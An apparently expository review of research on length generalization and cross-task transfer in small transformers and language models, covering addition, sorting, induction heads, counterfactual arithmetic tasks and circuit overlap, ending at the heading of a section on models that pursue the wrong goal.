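*Length generalization* means success on inputs longer than any seen in training. A pupil who can add three-digit numbers on paper can also add thirty-digit numbers, because every column works the same way. Length is therefore a fairly clean test of what a model has learned. People could disagree about whether a dead battery calls for a new refund rule, but the rules of addition clearly stay the same however long the numbers are. Length generalization is also easy to test, since a computer can produce any number of longer sums with their answers.

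A transformer trained on 20-digit numbers might fail this test even if it has learned to add, because it has never processed a 21st position and may be unable to find the right digits. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, avoided this problem by keeping the input at 256 tokens and changing only how far back the relevant tokens were. Their models learned to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy fell at other delays even though no position was new, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the only reason that models fail on longer inputs.

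### From chance to a hundred digits

Early transformers trained from scratch on addition could rarely add numbers even slightly longer than those in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that their transformers did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than the training examples. But the same kind of network, trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, counted almost perfectly in sequences of up to 100.

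They explained the difference by asking which procedures a transformer can compute easily, given that it has a fixed number of layers and works on all positions in parallel. To describe these procedures, they used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. RASP-L programs cannot loop. They can compare two positions or step to the next one, but can do no other arithmetic with positions. Counting has a short RASP-L program that doesn't depend on length: it finds the start and end numbers, looks at the last number written, writes the next one, and stops at the end number.

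Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program must exist for the task, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs. The conjecture matched their results on seven tasks. Their models generalized to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying a list without repeats, but not on addition, copying a list with repeats, or deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

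The conjecture also predicted the effects of changing a task. Addition is awkward for a transformer because it has to locate matching digits, and carries travel from right to left while the model writes from left to right. The researchers labelled each digit with a letter and reversed the answer, so 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7, with the answer b1a9. Once the training numbers were longer than 40 digits, most models could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even in sums like 381 + 619, where a carry runs the whole length. Models that wrote the answer in the usual order failed on those sums until the researchers made long carries as common in training as short ones. Writing out intermediate steps helped with the odd-or-even task but made finding the most frequent item harder, because those steps needed a more complicated program than the answer did.

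Zhou, Bradley and colleagues claim only that a model is likely to generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program for the task exists, not that the trained network contains that program. Later theorists replaced RASP-L with a more formal language, C-RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP account the most predictive so far, but notes that there is no general way to compute how long the training examples must be for a model to generalize.

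*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) addressed the problem of locating digits. It introduced Abacus embeddings, which give the same position signal to all digits with the same place value, such as the units of both numbers. Starting these signals at a random offset during training exposes the model to the ones it will need for longer numbers. Models trained this way on numbers of up to 20 digits could add numbers of 100 digits or more.

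Success still varied from run to run. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou (a different Zhou), Alon and colleagues combined reversed digits, letter labels and a flexible position encoding. After training on numbers of up to 40 digits, the best of ten runs added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. The runs differed only in their starting weights, and all ten were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Changing only the order of the training examples had a similar effect. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), models that wrote out each step reached 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums, but their results on longer sums also varied considerably with the random seed.

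In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) traced some of the variation in how models handle longer inputs to a proxy. A looped transformer passes its input through the same layers many times, and trainers often set the number of loops equal to the number of digits. A model can come to depend on that match. The researchers trained looped transformers on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60. Accuracy on the longer numbers had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across runs. For ordinary transformers it was under 1 point, because they all failed. When the researchers randomly varied the loop count by up to five in training, the spread shrank and typical accuracy rose. Varying it by up to ten also kept the spread small, but accuracy dropped back. They point out that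 a method that makes runs more consistent may do so by leading them all to a computation that doesn't generalize.

### Two ways to sort a list

According to the short-program conjecture, sorting should be easy for a transformer because it takes one line of RASP-L. But *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) found that some transformers learn to sort in a way that works on longer lists and others in a way that doesn't.

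The networks had two layers, with one attention head in each and no position encoding. In most experiments, a network had to sort 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from 1 up to a maximum such as 256, from smallest to largest. The networks saw the same examples in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All reached perfect accuracy early, and training continued long after that.

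The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the rest got almost no list right. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first kind *single-stage* and the second *two-stage*. Removing the first attention layer ruined both kinds. On lists longer than 16, only the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect.

A network sorts a list by repeatedly looking for the smallest number above the one it has just written. If the list contains 40, 41, 43 and 90, it should write 41 after 40. In a single-stage network, attention falls mostly on the right number and partly on slightly larger ones, and later components pick one of these candidates. This works when the numbers are well spaced but fails on runs of consecutive numbers, even in short lists.

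Such runs almost never occur in short random lists. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbours after sorting is

(N + 1) / (K + 1)

With N = 256, the average gap between neighboring numbers is about 15 in a list of 16 numbers, 4 in a list of 64, and exactly 1 in a list of all 256. A network trained on short lists can therefore reach perfect accuracy in training without learning to separate close numbers, but on a long list it has to separate them at nearly every step.

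In two-stage networks, the first layer mainly handles small gaps between numbers and the second handles wide ones. With the second attention layer removed, most of these networks still chose correctly whenever the next number was exactly one higher. For medium gaps, the first layer seems to set a rough upper limit and the second searches below it. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues waited until a network had just written 250, then forced the first layer to attend to a number they chose. The second layer then usually attended most to a number between 250 and the chosen one. That number rose as they raised the chosen one, levelling off at about 300. A narrower search leaves fewer numbers to confuse with the correct one. On lists eight times the training length, the first layer of a two-stage network gave noticeable attention to about 3 numbers at a time, compared with almost 9 in a single-stage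 network.

Only the two-stage network copes with longer lists, which doesn't fit well with the idea that unified learning generalizes better. By the ablation test, the single-stage network is more unified, because every case goes through the same attention layer. Ablating the second layer of a two-stage network hurts performance on wide gaps far more than on narrow ones, as expected of a fragmented learner.

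Single-stage networks trained on longer lists handle close numbers better, as we would expect if close numbers cause trouble because they are rare in training. On fully consecutive lists, single-stage networks trained on 32 numbers got 89% of individual predictions right, and those trained on 64 got them all right. However, every network could jump gaps only up to a certain size, beyond which it failed abruptly. This limit shrank as the training lists grew longer, because long lists seldom contain wide gaps.

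The researchers could also choose which kind of network they got by changing the starting weights. When both layers started with random weights of the same typical size (0.01), 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's starting size to 0.013 made all 100 two-stage, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead produced no two-stage networks. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights learns sooner, so a first layer that starts with larger weights may leave the second with nothing to learn. Task difficulty also affected the outcome. Drawing from a wider range of numbers favoured two-stage solutions, while giving the network more room to represent each number favoured single-stage ones.

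Whether a network can sort longer lists also depends on its design. In one experiment with two attention heads per layer, every network was single-stage and all of them sorted longer lists. Networks with only one layer also did so if that layer had two heads. Using a single stage therefore does not by itself prevent a network from sorting longer lists. Failures seem to occur because one head, working alone, often does not learn to separate close numbers.

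### Finding the smallest number, and making change

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to find the smallest of 16 numbers, and here the pattern reversed, with single-stage networks doing better on longer lists. Finding the minimum is the first step of sorting, but in this task the numbers ranged up to 4,096 and could repeat. Both kinds of network were highly accurate at the training length. Two-stage networks tended to make errors when many numbers were close to the minimum. Single-stage networks were more accurate on such lists but less accurate when numbers repeated.

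The researchers have a hypothesis about why repeats are hard. An attention head gives each number a score, and the number's share of attention is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose the minimum has score a₁, and there are n copies of the second-smallest number, each with score a₂. For the minimum to receive more attention than all the copies together, the network needs

e^(a₁) > n · e^(a₂), which means a₁ − a₂ > log n

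Any lead is enough with one copy, but with 100 copies the lead must exceed about 4.6. A second layer may help a network produce leads this large, which would explain why two-stage networks handle some lists with repeats better.

Longer lists hurt two-stage networks more than single-stage ones, because more of the numbers fall near the minimum, where two-stage networks fail. In sorting, crowding hurts the single-stage networks instead. The number of layers a network uses is therefore a poor predictor by itself of whether it will generalize. Generalization also depends on which inputs the network handles badly and whether those inputs become more common as lists grow.

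The third task was to make change greedily, by subtracting the largest coin that fits, then repeating with the remainder. With coins worth 1, 5, 12 and 30 and a target of 47, the network should write the remainders 17, 5 and 0. This is much like sorting, except that the network has to find the nearest number below instead of the nearest above. The networks were trained on sets of eight coins and tested on larger sets.

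On the coin task, when the researchers removed the second attention layer, the networks' accuracy spread across a broad range instead of splitting into two clusters, so labeling most of them "single-stage" or "two-stage" would be a matter of degree. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with extra coins, but this link was weaker than in sorting. Gatmiry and colleagues have not yet worked out which sets of coins cause the failures.

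They conclude that simplicity alone does not predict how a model will behave out of distribution. This doesn't refute the short-program conjecture, because the conjecture requires varied training data and lists of one fixed length are not very varied. The counting models of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues did not generalize at all when every training sequence had the same length. But the two-stage sorters did generalize from lists of a single length, so variety in length is not always necessary.

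### Four failures in three-digit addition

Not every failure on longer inputs comes from cases that were rare in training. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Adding a column involves two digits and an incoming carry, which gives 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and the training data included all of them. The models still could not add three-digit numbers. Shintani found four successive obstacles, each with its own remedy.

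Models that got 92% of sums right in the form 49+07=056 got almost none right when each number in the same sums had an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer form to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original form to 59%.

The hundreds digit was the next obstacle. In the sum of two numbers below 100, it is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. A model can therefore use the carry as a proxy for the hundreds digit and be right on every training example. In 201 + 760, where the tens column produces no carry, this rule gives 0 instead of 9. Training on examples that targeted this mistake made the models favour the true digit, but the same amount of extra training on familiar sums did not. Even so, fewer than 5% of complete answers were right.

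The models now often got the first two digits of an answer right and the last two wrong. More training on the first two barely helped. Training on the last two helped somewhat, and it helped most when the examples paired those digits with the correct first two. After this paired training, accuracy on sums with a carry into the hundreds column was 70%, compared with 42% for models given the same amount of other training.

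Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit, which tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. In a slightly larger model, examples designed to correct this raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

These models nearly fit the definition of fragmented procedures. They had seen every rule for a single column but lacked a way to join columns together, and each repair exposed another fault. There is little sign that the repairs produced a general method, since the models still got almost a fifth of the hardest three-digit sums wrong. But the networks were tiny even by the standards of this research, and Shintani changed their size between stages, so no single model was followed through all four obstacles.

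### Longer numbers in pretrained language models

Barman and colleagues found a similar collapse in language models that they fine-tuned on 50,000 sums each. They tried three aids. A column decoder replaces the text of each number with a numerical code and writes the answer digit by digit, starting with the units. Number signals keep the text but add numerical information to it, and the model gets extra training to track columns and carries. An Abacus-style scaffold marks the place value of each digit. The table shows the percentage of sums that each model got completely right.

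| Model | Longest numbers in training | Aid | Training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | None | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | None | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | None | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
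| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number signals | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | None | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number signals | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus-style scaffold | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | None | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number signals | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

Every aid helped with one or two extra digits, but only the scaffold helped much beyond that. The scaffold's 34% is still far below what Abacus embeddings achieved in models trained from scratch, so the rest of the training set-up probably matters a lot. The number signals improved Llama-3.2-1B's internal information about numbers, raising a probe's accuracy at reading the last digit of the sum from 13% to 85%, but the model still failed on longer numbers.

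Barman and colleagues also used their matched pairs of word problems to test whether models could form an abstract rule and then apply it. A model first wrote a general expression for one problem, such as (a − b − c) × d. It then received that expression and the numbers from the other problem, and had to work out the answer. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B had similar accuracy when solving the second problem directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own expressions, their accuracy was 86.9% and 72.0%, a much larger difference than their direct scores had shown.

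Larger numbers caused much bigger drops. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct expression for 191 of the 214 problems. It answered 181 of these correctly with the original numbers, but only 90 when the numbers reached 13 digits. Llama-3.1-70B still wrote the right expression more than 85% of the time, but got only 2.3% of the answers right.

The researchers conclude that models have not mastered abstraction, but for the large numbers the evidence points more towards difficulty with calculation. Qwen3-32B did about as badly when it received the same numbers without having to write an expression first (45.3%) as it did with its own expression (43.5%). It had usually found the right rule but could not reliably carry it out on 13-digit numbers, at least with its extended reasoning switched off.

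### Not knowing a rule and slipping in its execution

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, would reject that distinction. Wei argues that for a rule without exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned the rule, since a child who understands addition does not occasionally answer that 2 + 2 is 5. Wei also built a network that meets this standard. It updates each position based only on its neighbours, uses the same update everywhere, and rounds the result to a definite symbol after each step. The network has 99 adjustable weights. After training on 16-digit binary numbers, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to a million digits, including sums in which a carry crossed the entire number.

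This is too strong as a general claim about learning, because people who understand addition still make mistakes in long sums. Suppose a model's only errors are independent slips, and it gets each column right 99.9% of the time. Its accuracy will be below 100% at every length, falling from 98% (0.999²⁰) on 20-digit sums to 90% on 100-digit sums and 37% on 1,000-digit sums.

Slips should produce this sort of gradual decline, but many models decline far more sharply. Without an aid, SmolLM-135M got 95% of sums right at its training lengths of up to six digits. With a constant error rate per column, it should still have got more than 80% of ten-digit sums right, but it got none right with three or four extra digits. Barman and colleagues accept that a model could know a rule and still get gradually worse for lack of memory or precision, but they treat a sudden collapse as the sign that it has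 learned something else.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that more than 90% of their models' mistakes on 100-digit sums were single-digit errors, excluding two runs that failed almost completely. The errors were spread fairly evenly along the numbers, and carrying did not make them noticeably more common. This pattern looks like slips in execution, whereas the single-stage sorters' errors on close numbers look like a gap in what they had learned.

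A model can also score highly with a wrong rule. For example, a quus-like adder might lose any carry that has to pass through five columns in a row. With random digits, a column starts a carry 45% of the time, and it passes one along only if its digits add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time. The chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next five is therefore 0.45 × 0.1⁵, or about 1 in 220,000. A 20-digit sum has 15 columns where such a carry could start, so the adder would fail on roughly one random sum in 15,000. It would probably score 100% on a test of 1,000 random sums. The models of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues that wrote answers in the usual order had this kind of fault. They handled longer numbers with random digits but failed when the carries were long.

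A model can give a correct answer without following the rule. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked it to record every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its record was correct for only 24 of those. For 55,900 + 40,560, the recorded steps led to 100,000, but the model then gave the right answer, 96,460, so it must have found that answer in some other way.

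Wei's work on multiplication shows how hard it can be to tell whether a network has failed to learn a rule or failed to execute it. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), Wei breaks multiplication into one small step on a grid, which a network repeats until nothing changes. Five other designs, including transformers, learned the single step with 100% accuracy in training. All five failed completely on longer numbers, where they had to repeat the step on larger grids. Wei's explanation is that they could not apply the step stably at sizes not used in training. They may have learned the right step but been unable to execute the full procedure, or they may have learned a different step that works only on small grids. Wei's own network had a large advantage because its design already forced it to use the same local rule everywhere.

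The pattern of a model's errors is therefore more informative than its total score. If a tester can predict which inputs the model will get wrong, such as consecutive numbers or long carries, the model has probably learned a different rule. Errors that follow no pattern and disappear on a second attempt are more likely to be slips. Brown and Burton made the same distinction in children's subtraction, where a teacher who knows a pupil's bug can predict the next wrong answer.

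## When training on one task helps another

A transformer trained to add only short numbers usually fails on longer ones. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found that it often succeeds if it is also trained on a related task with longer numbers. This transfer could be a sign that the model's knowledge is unified, with one mechanism serving both tasks.

### Addition beside a longer task

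Cai and colleagues trained small transformers, with six layers of six attention heads each, to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the units first. The same models practised two simpler tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. In "no carry", the model adds each column and writes only the last digit of the result. In "carry only", it writes a 1 in every column that receives a carry and a 0 in the others. For 358 + 264, the answers are:

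| Task | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Carry only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Addition | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the first two rows column by column gives the third. If a column adds up to 10, the answer has a 0 there, because the carry row already includes the 1 that moves left. The models had therefore practised both halves of long addition, but had combined them only on numbers of up to 16 digits.

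Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. When training also included the two extra tasks, the best runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training on longer inputs was not enough to produce this improvement, because models still failed at longer additions when the extra task was to copy the first of the two numbers, in the same format as a sum.

"No carry" and "carry only" supply nearly all of a long sum, so their help is not very surprising. Subtraction is a better test because its answers do not contain the sum, and practising it on up to 32 digits also helped. So did multiplication with written steps, which extended addition from 8 digits towards 16. Outside arithmetic, models that practised reversing strings of letters and switching their case as separate tasks on longer strings learned to do both at once at that length. Two ways of searching a maze each helped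 the other on larger mazes.

The results varied greatly between random seeds. Cai and colleagues ran each combination of tasks five times with the same data, and only some runs transferred well. Even within a run, accuracy on 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, the longest inputs in any task. The models had not learned a method of addition that works at every length, so whatever the tasks shared worked only up to a limited length.

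Transfer was best when the longest inputs in the two kinds of task differed by no more than a factor of two. Cai and colleagues varied both limits between 4 and 256 digits and measured the gap in accuracy between addition and its companion tasks, averaged over test lengths. This measure partly favours similar limits, because if accuracy on both tasks collapses at 32 digits, the gap is small even if neither task helps the other. The gap also grew when the companion tasks were much longer, which is more informative. The researchers suspect that the models then learn the difference in length itself, which would mean that the models use length to sort inputs into separate cases.

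Language pretraining also helped. Cai and colleagues took snapshots of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps into its pretraining, and fine-tuned them on addition and on finding the shortest path through a maze. The later the snapshot, the better the fine-tuned model handled inputs longer than those it had practised. Before fine-tuning, the model got almost no sums right in this format, and the maze task used tokens it had never seen, so it had not simply memorized the tasks. But it is unclear from this result what carried over, because more pretraining improves many abilities at once.

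Larger models can transfer a general skill at following rules. In *Beyond Single-Task*, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion weights to carry out written rules step by step on many tasks other than addition. After fine-tuning on one- to five-digit sums, the model got 95% of 30-digit sums right, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model without this training.

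Related tasks can also interfere with each other. Nevermann and Gros trained transformers on both their delayed copying task and selective copying, in which the model copies only the even numbers. With rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each token's position, adding selective copying mostly worsened performance at unfamiliar delays. In another of their experiments, they trained models with no position encoding on ordinary copying at delays of 15 to 25 and selective copying at delays of 45 to 55. The models improved at ordinary copying around the longer delays but got worse at it between 15 and 25. On rotary encoding, Cai and colleagues found nearly the opposite, since their models transferred better with it than with no position encoding. The studies may disagree because they used different tasks, but trainers cannot assume that a related task will help.

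Sometimes training on one task only helps a model learn another sooner. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that training on addition slightly improved models' multiplication of longer numbers after 250 training steps. After 800 steps, the addition training made no difference because the models handled longer numbers well with or without it.

### Comparing the heads that two tasks use

Cai and colleagues suspected that transfer occurs when two tasks use the same attention heads. They ablated each of a model's 36 heads in turn by replacing its output with its average output, and recorded how far accuracy fell on each task. The results for each task form a 6 × 6 map of how much each head matters. If ablating one head lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on addition and 30 on subtraction, the two maps differ by 10 points at that head. The average difference over all 36 heads measures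 how differently the two tasks depend on them.

The researchers also compared attention directly, by summing the differences between the two tasks in each head's attention weight at each position. They tracked both measures during training as transfer appeared and disappeared.

For addition and subtraction, both differences shrank when transfer improved and grew when it got worse. In the string tasks, the difference in ablation maps still changed with transfer, but the difference in attention did not. Neither changed with transfer when the companion task was unrelated copying. The ablation maps are probably the better guide because they measure which heads affect the answer, and heads can attend to different places without changing it.

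These results are only correlations. Cai and colleagues did not force two tasks to share heads, or prevent them from sharing, to see whether transfer changed. Sharing may cause transfer, or some other change during training may cause both. On some inputs, the ablation measure may even correlate with success automatically, because ablating a head cannot lower accuracy on a task the model already fails. If a model cannot add 25-digit numbers at all, its addition map for those numbers will contain only zeros and will not resemble the map of any task it can do.

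### Parts of an adder reused for subtraction

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer until it added almost perfectly, copied its weights into a larger untrained one, and trained the result on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the 14 models they trained this way quickly became accurate at both operations.

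Addition and subtraction have a similar structure, which makes reuse plausible. In each, the model has to work out whether a column passes something to the next one, and sometimes the column alone does not settle it:

| | Yes | No | Depends on the columns to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this column produce a carry? | Digits add up to 10 or more | Digits add up to 8 or less | Digits add up to 9 |
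| Does this column need to borrow? | Top digit is smaller | Top digit is larger | Digits are equal |

Quirke and colleagues examined what each part of one combined model did, where a part is an attention head or a processing block at one position in the problem. The model used 96 parts, and 48 of them came from the original adder. Of those 48, 42 contributed to addition and 40 to subtractions with a positive answer, so at least 34 contributed to both. A part that had computed the last digit of a column's sum typically learned to compute the column's difference as well.

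To learn subtraction, the new model had to change the parts copied from the adder. Accuracy fell when the researchers reset those parts to their original weights every 100 steps. Models trained on both operations from scratch also became accurate and shared parts between the operations. The experiment therefore shows that a network will use the same parts for both operations, but it is weaker evidence that learning addition first makes subtraction easier to learn.

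It also showed that ablating parts one at a time can miss parts the model needs. In a model for six-digit problems, the researchers kept only the parts they had found useful through these ablations and neutralized the rest. The model retained only about 50% of its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative answer. The ablations had missed several heads that deliver the borrow, because each had backups. Restoring about ten parts brought accuracy back to at least 94% of normal. Cai and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time, so their maps could miss shared heads for the same reason.

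### How varied data favours a general rule

Training data can affect whether a model learns a general mechanism in the first place. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. If T is the trigger, the sequence

a b T x c d T

should continue with x. A model can solve this by finding the earlier T and copying the token after it. An attention head that does this is called an *induction head*.

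In the training data, however, the stretches of irrelevant tokens before the first and second triggers were always equal in length. The answer was therefore always the middle token, and a model could be right every time by copying it. On a sequence with unequal stretches, such as a b T x c d e f T, this shortcut gives c instead of x.

No training example distinguishes the two rules, but Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of lengths can determine which one a simple transformer learns. Let q_ℓ be the share of training sequences whose stretches are ℓ tokens long. The outcome depends on

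R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where the maximum and the sum run over all the lengths in the data. The top of the fraction reflects how strongly training teaches the shortcut. The middle falls at a different position for each length, so the model has to learn the shortcut separately for each, and what matters is the length that teaches it most strongly. The bottom reflects the induction head, which works the same way at every length, so all the examples strengthen it together.

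R is 1 if every sequence has the same length, about 0.14 if ℓ is spread evenly from 10 to 19, and about 0.04 if it is spread evenly from 10 to 109. If R is low enough, the model learns the induction head, which handles unequal stretches. Otherwise it learns the shortcut, which fails on some of them. R has to be lower when there are more different triggers, because the model sees fewer examples of each.

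The proof covers a one-layer transformer that takes one large training step on each of its two sets of weights and receives information about the previous token as part of its input. The paper's experiments with ordinary training showed a similar switch between the two rules. Variety also helped in Nevermann and Gros's copying task. As they widened the range of training delays from 0–5 to 0–50, the models succeeded at more unfamiliar delays, but this gain grew more slowly than the range.

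Kawata and colleagues' result suggests that trainers can sometimes avoid a wrong rule without finding a single example that exposes it. But variety worked here because the wrong rule was fragmented into a separate rule for each length, so varied data gave the model little practice at each one. Asking about more subjects would not weaken "always choose A" in the same way, since that rule is identical for every question.

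### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Testers can also look for transfer by changing one rule of a task that a model already does well. In base 9, a column produces a carry when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. Someone can adapt to this if they know why people carry, but not if they have only memorized sums in base 10.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made 11 tasks of this kind. They asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, to work with a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. To check that a model had understood the change, they also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 and the other models usually beat chance on the changed tasks but did consistently worse than on the originals.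 Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer.

Those models are now several generations old, and a drop in accuracy can have other causes. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) responds to similar results from tests of letter-string analogies with a shuffled alphabet. It argues that the models could reason by analogy but were bad at counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. Yan and colleagues' test with invented digits has a similar weakness.

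Newer reasoning models can adapt the column method to another base. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gave several of them Wu and colleagues' addition prompt. The paper reproduces working for 66 + 50 in base 7 that uses two methods. One adds the columns, rewrites 6 + 5 as one seven and four units, and reaches 146. The other converts both numbers to base 10, adds 48 and 35 to get 83, and converts the sum back to 146. The right answer alone would not show whether a model had adjusted its rule for carrying or done the addition in base 10.

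A single failed attempt also doesn't show whether a model lacks the method or made a slip. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) addresses this by giving models 32 attempts at each problem, in base 7 and in base 10, and counting the problems they never solve. Comparing the bases still requires care, because the same number of digits covers a smaller range in base 7. For example, the largest six-digit number in base 7 equals 117,648 in base 10.

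Developers can also train a model to use another base without telling it to. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models trained on problems written entirely in base 9, with the base never stated, so that 7 + 5 = 13. A question such as 2 + 3 cannot test whether a model is using base 9, because the answer is 5 in either base. The paper claims only that the convention transfers to new problems of the same kind, not that the models have revised their arithmetic in general.

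Tests that check only final answers can miss knowledge that two tasks share. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers 92% of questions such as which day is three days after Friday, but it cannot do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, which is the same calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced how the model answers the calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using 28 neurons that it also uses for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. Later layers turn 14 into February.

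The evidence for this shared adder comes from interventions. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activity the other way, from month questions the model had got wrong into ordinary sums, the model gave the right total in 63% of cases. Asked which month comes twenty months after October, for example, the model could compute 10 + 20 = 30 and still fail to convert 30 to June. Its adding was unified across these tasks, and many of its mistakes came from the step that wraps totals above 12 back to the start of the year.

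### Whether overlap predicts transfer in advance

Overlap between mechanisms is useful to a trainer only if it predicts transfer before training. One obstacle is that overlap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared *circuits*, the sets of components responsible for a behaviour, for six tasks in five language models. When they counted whole attention heads and processing blocks, the circuits of unrelated tasks were largely the same. For circuits found by one standard method, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own.

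With that method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The circuits that it and a second standard method found for the same task overlapped even less, at 0.23. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to each task, but they varied so much between examples that the neurons common to a task typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit.

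Low overlap can be misleading too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with quite different connections can perform each other's functions almost equally well. Desai and Pendharkar's *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) found something similar across tasks when it studied how the model Qwen2.5-7B moves around seven cycles, including weekdays, months and musical notes. The neurons that mattered for different cycles had a median overlap of only 0.12. The researchers switched off one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, then filled them with activity recorded during the first task. This restored performance far better when both tasks required the same move, such as two steps forward, than when they required different moves.

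A match between the operations therefore predicted repair, but Desai and Pendharkar could not predict which pairs of tasks would repair each other best. Neither the number of shared neurons nor a finer measure of how similarly two tasks moved around their circles helped much. Their experiment also copied activity within a trained model, so the same pattern might not hold for what a model learns in training.

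Training on one task can harm performance on another even when the two share many components. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one task, such as judging whether a review is positive, and tested them on a very different one, such as translation. Performance on the second task usually fell, and it fell further when the two tasks shared more components. Freezing the shared components and training only the rest recovered some of the lost performance. This intervention is better evidence of causation than the correlations in Cai and colleagues' study. It suggests that shared components carry the effects of training from one task to another, whether good or bad.

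So far, the better ways to predict whether training on one task will help another use the tasks and the data. Kawata and colleagues' R can be calculated before training starts. *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks* (Awasthi, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) derives a set of companion tasks from the structure of the main one and proves that, under its assumptions, a model that does well on all of them will also handle longer inputs. Training on such tasks made models better at sorting and reversing longer sequences. Shared vocabulary can also matter. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) reports that a grammar rule based on sentence structure carried over from one language to another when the two shared words, but hardly at all when they shared none.

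Overlap of mechanism, by contrast, mostly describes transfer after it has happened. None of these experiments used overlap measured before joint training to predict whether one task would help the other. Cai and colleagues' models would suit such a test because runs with the same data but different seeds transferred very differently. If the heads that two tasks shared early in training predicted which runs would later transfer well, trainers could spot likely failures in time to intervene.

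## Models that competently pursue the wrong goal

Models that fail at addition or sorting mostly lack part of a skill. The best-known models with the wrong goal are agents trained to play video games and language models trained on harmful examples. To repair such a model, a trainer needs to know whether it learned one wrong concept or several procedures that together look like one concept.

### The coin that moved

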